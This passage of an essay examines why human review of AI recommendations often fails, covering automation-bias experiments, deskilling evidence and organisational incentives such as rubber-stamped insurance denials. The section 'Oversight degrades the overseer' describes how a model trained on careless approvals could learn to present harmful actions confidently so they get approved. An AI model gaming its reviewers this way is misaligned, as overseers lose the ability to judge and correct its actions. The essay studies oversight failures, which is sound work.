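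In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
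|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have seen no benefit from experience. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong grade in over half the cases. The gap between the two columns may also overstate the effect of the suggestions, since radiologists disagree about grades even without AI and the 12 cases with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest.

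### Doctors with flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations.

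Physicians given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases in the flawed-advice group, against 90.5% in the other group. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, physicians in the flawed-advice group were right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong, and their error rate in those cases was about four times that of colleagues with sound advice.

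The physicians spent more than 12 minutes on each case, so fatigue and haste are unlikely explanations. But the trial had no comparison group without access to AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Some physicians who missed a diagnosis after seeing flawed advice might also have missed it without AI. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. It does show that physicians can make these errors after the kind of training that the AI Act's awareness requirement might encourage.

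A larger trial did measure clinicians' accuracy without AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that among 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, deliberately biased AI lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, even when it came with explanations. Some of these clinicians would have been right without seeing the AI's answer.

### Choosing between equally good candidates

Employers often answer concerns about biased hiring software by pointing to the recruiter who makes the decision. In one survey, about 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject no applicant without human review (University of Washington, 2025). Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the university, a different team from the one that wrote *Humanwashing*, tested how much protection that review offers. Their paper, *No Thoughts Just AI*, analyses 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people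 recruited online.

In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. The first scenario had no AI recommendation. In the others, simulated AI recommendations were neutral, moderately biased at rates based on real language models, or severely biased, with every recommended candidate from one racial group.

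Without AI, participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally. For high-status jobs, the estimated chance that they would favour white candidates was 49% without AI, 75% when the AI was moderately biased towards white candidates and 90% when it was severely biased towards them. When the AI favoured non-white candidates instead, the chance fell to 25% under moderate bias and 9% under severe bias. Under moderate bias, participants favoured each group at rates statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them in some conditions. The researchers found no sign that hiring experience made a difference.

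The 90% figure needs careful interpretation because participants had to choose three of four equally qualified candidates. Every valid choice contained two men from one group and one from the other, so "favouring" white candidates meant choosing two of them instead of one. Nothing in the résumés gave participants a reason to reject the AI's choice. Using a recommendation to break a tie isn't clearly automation bias in any single decision, but it does harm if every recruiter breaks ties the same way, because one group then gets more interviews. A reviewer who handles one vacancy at a time can't easily notice this pattern, so approving each shortlist separately offers little protection against this kind of bias.

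### Why explanations raise agreement

A field experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School and elsewhere found that giving reviewers the reasons behind a recommendation could make them less likely to catch a bad one, even though a bad reason should help expose it. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) describe how 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a global health competition with no AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

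The abstract of the working paper *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that, over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI agreed with its recommendation 19 percentage points more often than those without. The effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection. Adding rationales to the recommendations made evaluators more likely to comply but did not improve the quality of their decisions. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the paper, in which rationales substantially increased the number of entries that evaluators rejected but an expert panel would have advanced.

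When the AI advised rejection on subjective grounds, the rationale raised compliance by 12 points, among experts and non-experts alike. It made no significant difference when the grounds were objective and an evaluator could check them against the entry. An evaluator can check whether an entry lacks a prototype, but a claim that it is not innovative enough is harder to disprove, and a fluent paragraph can make that claim sound considered.

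Language models can also write a fluent paragraph supporting either verdict. Lane and colleagues point out that the same process of generating plausible text produces both the recommendation and the rationale, so the rationale may not show how the system reached its answer. If wrong recommendations come with prose as good as that of right ones, the prose doesn't help the reviewer tell them apart. It may still make the reviewer feel that someone has already checked the recommendation.

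More agreement does not always mean worse decisions. Suppose the AI is right with probability $q$ on a question with two possible answers. If an explanation raises agreement by $a$ percentage points when the AI is right and $b$ points when it is wrong, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = qa - (1-q)b.$$

Consider the case where an AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes reviewers 5 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, but the share of the AI's errors they catch falls by 5 points. The explanation has made them more willing to agree without making them better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. An organisation that measures only average accuracy would see a small improvement and could miss that reviewers were catching fewer of the AI's errors.

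In a preregistered experiment, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions. Accuracy didn't change significantly, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a 2-point gain. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations also made people worse at telling good predictions from bad ones, which would be a greater concern.

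### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Citations should be safer than rationales because a reviewer can check the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 dermatology physicians and an AI system that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% on the initial answers to 82.6% on the final ones.

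The citations were useful evidence of whether the system was right. It was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one source supported the system's answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. The table shows how often physicians gave up their own answer when either their answer or the system's was right, but not both.

| Physician's view of the citations | Gave up a wrong answer for the system's right one | Gave up a right answer when the system was wrong |
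|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the system | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported the system | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians were about four times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one when no source seemed to support the system, but only about 1.2 times as likely when one did. The apparent support removed most of their ability to tell when they should change their minds, even though they had all committed to an answer first.

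The wrong-advice column covers only 48 decisions. The supportive citations were also not randomly assigned, so physicians who already found the system's answer persuasive may have been more willing to see support in a source. Chanda and colleagues also argue that the physicians did not defer indiscriminately. Overall, the physicians kept their right answer in 64.6% of the cases where the system was wrong. The danger is concentrated in wrong answers that look well sourced, which a quick check of the references is least likely to expose.

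### Who resists a convincing explanation

A *Nature Medicine* study published in August 2026 compared lay people with primary care physicians at diagnosing skin conditions from images. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also saw a language model's explanation, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

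The physicians largely resisted the wrong answers. Adding explanations to the AI's answers did not significantly improve their accuracy, but their confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they saw explanations. A physician can check a claim about a lesion's border against the image and many lesions seen before, while most lay people have only the image and may not know what an irregular border looks like. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the effect of explanations fades sharply, though not completely, with clinical training.

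People can accept a wrong recommendation even when they have the evidence to reject it, if using that evidence takes effort. PsyPost describes an experiment in which some participants could ask a chatbot about logic puzzles. The puzzles tempt people towards a wrong intuitive answer, but anyone can solve them by working through the information given. Across the full series of experiments, which involved 1,372 people, participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

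### People who overrule the machine

Some reviewers do catch the machine's errors in ordinary work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect use software that scores each child's risk to help them decide whether to investigate. A technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), comparing the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen.

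Staff changed their decisions after the software arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they followed its recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, so they must have been responding to something else about the cases. They had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's history in the county's records. The finding shows that staff in a busy public service with real consequences were using their own judgment, though it does not mean that they caught every error.

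Judges also depart from software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Kentucky made these risk assessments mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed their practice at first but drifted back towards their old habits. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that risk scores did influence sentences, but judges used them less over time and were systematically lenient towards young defendants, whom the software rated as high risk. Many judges consider young people less blameworthy, so they may have been lenient for that reason rather than because they thought the predictions were wrong.

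Being willing to overrule a machine also doesn't make someone good at it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random, like reviewer B's rejections in the insurance example. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to unusually striking events.

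### What separates these settings

The clearest difference is whether people had information independent of the recommendation. Allegheny's staff had the phone call, and the most successful judges seem to have used facts from the courtroom. The hiring participants had only résumés that gave them no reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another. But the radiologists could see the mammogram and the students could see the gauges, and both groups still often followed bad advice. People may trust the machine over a second source of evidence, although that source makes it possible to catch an error.

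Experience with a task seems to help when it lets people get more information from the evidence. It helped the radiologists grade mammograms and the physicians diagnose skin conditions. It made no detectable difference when people chose between equal candidates or judged whether an entry was innovative, tasks that gave even an expert little to check. Many of Allegheny's staff had also screened calls before the software was introduced, so they had some idea of what they would have decided without it.

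The type of error may matter too. Researchers who plant mistakes usually make them plausible, while a technical fault can produce a score that makes no sense for the family. Allegheny's staff might have done much worse if the wrong scores had been plausible. No study has tested the same reviewers on both kinds of error, with and without independent information, so the size of each effect is unknown.

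The insurance employee is in a weak position on most of these counts. She reads the same file as the software, so she has no separate information, such as a phone call, to weigh against its recommendation. If she has never assessed claims without the software, she also has little basis for knowing when to give her own reading more weight. She could still notice the symptom in the doctor's letter, but she would have to trust her reading of one line over a system that has usually been right.

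## Loss of skill among the people who review

An insurance employee who once assessed claims by hand can compare the software's recommendation with her own judgment. After several years of approving recommendations, she may have forgotten how to assess a claim, and a colleague who joined after the software arrived may never have learned. Both are cases of deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. A shorter queue might help a reviewer who is tired, but it won't restore the ability to tell a sound refusal from a bad one.

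### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how the operators of industrial plants lose skill when their work is automated. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer could not automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. They get out of practice because they no longer control the plant from day to day, yet taking over after a failure requires more skill than routine control.

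An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, and then can't easily tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. Lack of practice also makes it harder to work out what has gone wrong, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Bainbridge writes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most investment in training.

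Companies install a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to confirm that it is working well. Bainbridge asks how a person can know which of the machine's decisions to accept if companies automated them because human judgment wasn't good enough.

An insurance reviewer rarely has to act within seconds, so her job depends more on diagnosis than on manual skill, but diagnosis may fade faster without practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews research in which airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the cognitive skills that hand flying requires. It also describes a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a hand-flown approach better than total flying experience did. Long experience may therefore do little to preserve the skills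 of a reviewer who has stopped practising.

### Losing a skill, never having it, and losing track

A person can also keep a skill but be unable to use it because they lack what researchers call situation awareness, or knowledge of what is currently going on. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from a machine hasn't had that time. Similarly, an expert programmer who returns to an agent after an hour may not know what it has changed. She needs a good summary and time to read it, whereas someone who has lost the skill needs practice.

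*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill that someone once had. It describes deskilling as the most visible of the failures it discusses, because a doctor's results fall below their earlier ones. A newcomer who never learned the skill has no earlier results for comparison. The paper also describes deskilling as the easiest of these failures to treat in principle, by bringing back the lost practice.

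An organisation may not notice the loss of skill for years. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Likewise, an insurer's older staff, who once assessed claims unaided, could review AI decisions well for a decade. The insurer could conclude that the arrangement works before the last of them retires.

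### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021. It then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the researchers could compare procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with procedures done without AI in the three months after.

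Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists time trends, seasonal variation and other differences between patients as remaining possible explanations.

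*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects further objections, including that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Critics also note that the average number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, but this objection is weak because the number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same, but doctors found them only about six times per 100 procedures, so the study could have missed a sizeable change.

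Three months of occasional AI use seems too short to erase skills built over decades. The doctors may instead have looked less carefully on days without AI because they had grown used to software pointing things out. Patients would be worse off either way, but doctors could probably reverse a change in habit.

A Norwegian trial gives some support to this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

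| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. Any loss of performance might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI.

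The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The margin of error is also wide enough to include a fall in their detection rate to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in the Polish study. Inexperienced doctors would normally improve over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, but the trial had no group learning without AI to show by how much. Their apparently stable results could therefore conceal a failure to gain skill.

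Other colonoscopy studies tend to support the Norwegian result. Pedersen and colleagues describe research by Okumura and others in which unassisted detection held up over three years after AI was introduced, though natural learning could have masked a loss there too. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the finding a reassuring signal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later independent work, but the study included only six doctors.

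### Programmers learning something new

The evidence that AI can stop people acquiring a skill is stronger because it includes a randomized experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. Shen did the work as a fellow at Anthropic, where Tamkin is a researcher.

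The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% and 67%, a gap of 17 points. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code and smallest on questions about reading it. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how.

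Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
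| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33%. But people chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable to begin with, so telling everyone to copy them might not close the gap. The quiz also came immediately after the tasks, so it doesn't show what anyone would remember a month later.

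Other research also finds that results depend on how people use AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people used AI more when it was cheaper to consult. Those who asked it for help did worse once it was gone, but they may have asked because they were already struggling. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming. Users whose practice records showed signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite student contests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that experiments can detect AI's effects on skill, but nobody can yet measure them across the millions of people who use AI at work.

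### Measuring the skill of judging

Writing code and judging someone else's code overlap, but a person can be good at one and poor at the other. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry et al., 2025) is the closest study of whether AI weakens judgment over time. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

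Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21% on average. On the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. Rani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation.

Their other measure makes that doubtful. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had talked to the chatbot, did not change significantly over the month, and a lasting loss of skill should have lowered it. People may instead have put less effort into the last few items after a long conversation with a chatbot that was nearly always right. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, also points out that no group went through the month without AI, so the decline might have happened anyway. He proposes testing people on new claims after a delay, and comparing those who practised with AI, those who practised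 alone and those who did not practise.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) measured how well 36 people oversaw AI agents, but not whether they got worse at it over time. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Reviewers who lack the skill to find a mistake may also be unable to notice that they haven't looked in the right place.

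### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues combined these concerns in August 2026, arguing more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". As AI agents do more of the work, people get less practice at gathering evidence and questioning conclusions. They start to take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Watching an agent that seldom needs help is also dull, so they lose track of what it is doing. This leaves them poorly prepared to step in on unusual cases, where they are most needed.

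Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers count careless approvals as signs of success when training the next model, it could learn to produce whatever gets approved easily, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Reviewers would then find it harder to spot problems, and their approvals would become an even worse guide for the next round of training.

When a model is trained on reviewers' approvals, careless reviewing could teach it to present harmful actions confidently, even if nobody intends this. Suppose a careful reviewer approves 99% of sound actions and 10% of harmful ones. The model is then rewarded much more often for acting soundly. Now suppose a tired reviewer approves 97% of sound actions and 95% of harmful ones. If confident wording raises approval of a harmful action to 98%, the model would be rewarded more often for that action than for a sound one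 described plainly.

The evidence is much better for some steps in this argument than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Delegating work to AI weakens unaided skill | Measured in learners by experiment; contested in experienced doctors |
| Weaker skill makes people miss more of the AI's errors | Inferred, partly from lower scores on finding errors in code |
| Careless approvals enter training as signs of success | A plausible use of feedback, but not measured |
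| Models trained this way become harder to oversee | Inferred from related findings, such as people's preference for models that flatter them |

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop potential. A developer could weaken it by training on whether the code later worked instead of whether someone clicked "approve". Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers increasingly use feedback from AI systems in place of human feedback. They see this as another reason human feedback is a weak corrective, but it would also reduce the influence of careless human approvals on the model.

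The slogan is also stronger than the evidence supports. Most of the studies concern people who hand their work to AI rather than people who oversee it. A reviewer who forms her own view of each claim, and later learns whether she was right, is practising the skill she needs. Bainbridge similarly notes that operators of plants with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in controlling the process. The reviewers most at risk are those who have already stopped judging, through approval fatigue or automation bias. Their involvement can become permanently nominal, because even if they start reading the files again, they may no longer know what to look for.

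### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will learn when to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine offers results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise a long series of actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They also cite users who say they find it hard to stay attentive, but such reports can't show whether the difficulty will last.

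There are signs of adaptation. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports that junior developers say they use AI mainly where they can check the result. They were more cautious than earlier research had suggested, because mistakes have worse consequences for newcomers. Their rule is sensible for people who know whether they can check the result, but the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* wrongly thought they had checked enough. People are more likely to adapt when they find out about their mistakes, and a reviewer may not find out that they wrongly refused a patient if the patient never appeals.

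### Skills that may be safe to lose

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can serve every purpose of human code review at lower cost, and that keeping a human reviewer only creates a queue. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, in which an automated check caught far more than people did, supports part of this argument. If the paper is right, the loss of reviewing skill does little harm, but an organisation can't then present its human reviewers as a safeguard.

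Losing a skill is less dangerous if the work can stop when the machine fails. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down was simple and cheap, which it isn't for an aircraft in flight. An insurer could delay most routine claims for a day while it repaired its software. But it would still need people who could recognise wrong refusals when the software appeared to be working.

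Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show how a better automated check can leave an organisation less prepared for a failure. In their example, an organisation keeps its staff in practice when the check is mediocre, but no longer finds this worthwhile when the check is excellent.

| Automated check | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
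| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These figures come from the model's assumptions, so they illustrate a mechanism but don't estimate its size. The second organisation may still have chosen well. Even if its staff never regained any skill, it would catch more errors overall unless the check was down more than about 19% of the time. In the model, staff start retraining at once, and the gap shrinks to 6 points within ten periods. The choice looks worse if a single error while the check is down could be catastrophic, or if an attacker could wait for the check to fail.

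The unpractised staff could also compensate by accepting more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors when the check first failed. Retraining people after a failure leaves a gap. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to count, they need to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum to stay above that minimum until the training counts.

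### Training people to review

Reviewers may not need to do the original work if they can learn to judge it directly. Radiologists, for example, become good at reading scans by reading them. Gan and Gan cite research in which medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. In the Trio experiment, programmers who had AI fell furthest behind those without it at finding errors, probably because they had fixed fewer on their own. Reviewers may therefore also need practice fixing errors, not just looking at finished work.

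Bainbridge accepted that simulators could help, but noted that they cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. She recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems instead of fixed responses. An insurer could train new reviewers on old claims whose correct outcome it knows, giving them feedback they rarely get from live work. They would learn to catch the software's mistakes in those claims, but the next version might make different ones.

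## Why organisations keep reviewers who change nothing

A reviewer can be alert, skilled and sceptical and still decide nothing, because she has no time to read the files, no power to change the outcome or no reason to try. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "fictional human oversight". Their perspective paper has no new data, but it usefully lists what a reviewer may lack: time, expertise, evidence, authority and incentives. Managers control most of these, so an organisation that goes years without supplying them may be keeping the reviewer for something other than her judgment.

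### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies this problem in companies. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the model, a subordinate investigates several possible projects and recommends one to his superior. She can investigate too, but that takes effort. If she learns what the projects are worth, she picks the one she prefers, whatever he recommended. If she learns nothing, she does best to accept his proposal, because some of the alternatives are bad and she can't tell which. He then has real authority, although she can still overrule him.

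Let $E$ be the chance that the superior informs herself and $e$ the chance that the subordinate does. Her favourite project is worth $B$ to her, and his favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ is at most 1 and measures how well their interests match. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

The first term comes from decisions she makes using her own knowledge, and the second from proposals she approves on trust. Each unit increase in $E$ therefore gains her $(1-\alpha e)B$. Informing herself is worth half of $B$ when $\alpha e$ is 0.5, but only 3% of $B$ when it is 0.97, in which case she will rarely bother.

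When the insurer's software takes the subordinate's place, the employee has less reason to open the file as its recommendations improve. She therefore loses real authority even though her job description stays the same.

An uninformed superior isn't always powerless. Aghion and Tirole note that if one option would seriously harm her, and the subordinate can prove that his proposal is a different one, she can withhold approval until he does. The insurance employee could likewise use her formal authority to demand evidence, although this only helps if she can check it. She could reject any refusal that arrives without the relevant plan clause and the page of the patient's record that supports it.

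The model also implies that a company gains from giving its managers slightly too much to supervise, because subordinates who expect their boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects. This reasoning doesn't apply to software, which doesn't lose motivation when a reviewer rejects its recommendations.

### How many cases a reviewer can decide

Workload puts a ceiling on real authority. If understanding a case takes $t$ minutes, and a reviewer has $T$ minutes for $n$ cases, then

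$$\text{share she can decide on her own knowledge} \leq \frac{T}{n \times t},$$

up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose the insurance employee has 480 minutes a day and needs 12 minutes to understand a claim. She can decide all of 40 claims, but only a tenth of 400. If she divides her day equally among the 400, she has 72 seconds for each and may not understand any of them.

A reviewer who reads 40 of 400 claims could catch more errors if triage selected the claims most likely to be wrong. If 3% of recommendations are wrong, the 400 claims contain 12 errors. Forty claims chosen at random would include about one of them, so even a perfect reader would catch only about 10% of the errors. If good triage put 9 of the 12 errors among her 40 claims, she could catch 75%.

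Much then depends on who chooses which claims the employee reviews. If the software passes on only the claims it is unsure about, the employee won't see the errors it makes confidently. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from a boss deliberately intervening only in important matters. An insurer could sensibly do the second, but it should then admit that the software decides the other 360 claims instead of putting the employee's name on all 400.

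The ceiling is not fixed, because $t$ can fall. A summary that cut reading time from 12 minutes to 3 would let the employee decide 160 claims a day. But if the software wrote the summary, she would be relying on its account of the file, and some of her added authority would be only formal. If 200 claims depend on whether the plan covers a particular test, she can also settle that question once for all of them. And she may catch some glaring errors without understanding the whole file.

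Deadlines further reduce checking. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the sooner a decision loses its value, the less time the superior spends investigating before she approves it. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without checking at all.

### What the signature is for

A reviewer who decides nothing can still be useful to her employer. Her signature may satisfy a law that requires a person to make the decision. It may also reassure customers, since a refusal signed by a doctor looks like a medical judgment.

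A reviewer can also take the blame when the system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that a person can be blamed for a failure over which they had little control, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it at that person's expense. Her argument doesn't require anyone to have planned this.

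In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes the safety driver of a self-driving Uber test car as a "liability sponge". The car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. The example is imperfect because the driver could have watched the road and braked. Htin replies that people predictably lose attention when they monitor a system that rarely fails, so a company that relies on their vigilance shares the fault.

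Blame can also discourage reviewers from using the authority they have. Htin describes how social workers who use predictive software are blamed for ignoring the data if they overrule it and a tragedy results, and for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates. The EDPS warns that reviewers may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it was right.

Suppose the insurance employee would get twice as much blame for wrongly overruling the software as for wrongly approving its recommendation. To protect herself, she should overrule it only when she is more than two-thirds sure it is wrong, so she will approve some recommendations she thinks are probably mistaken. More time or training wouldn't fix this, but her manager could by treating both mistakes alike.

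Aghion and Tirole report that legal specialists in the 1990s increasingly thought liability should take account of real authority. On that view, a parent company with few subsidiaries to supervise should bear more responsibility for the harm one of them causes. By the same reasoning, an employee who has 40 claims a day to review should bear more responsibility for her approvals than one who has 400, and the manager who set the quota of 400 should bear much of the rest.

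### Cigna's batch denials

The health insurer Cigna provides the best-documented example of a workload that left little room for judgment. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum, describes a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). The system compares claims with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. When a claim doesn't match, the system sends it to a company doctor for refusal.

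Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor described the process as "click and submit", with 50 refusals taking about ten seconds. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. PxDx is much simpler than modern AI, and Cigna (2025) denies in court papers that PxDx is an "algorithm". But the doctor's role is the same as that of someone approving an AI system's recommendations.

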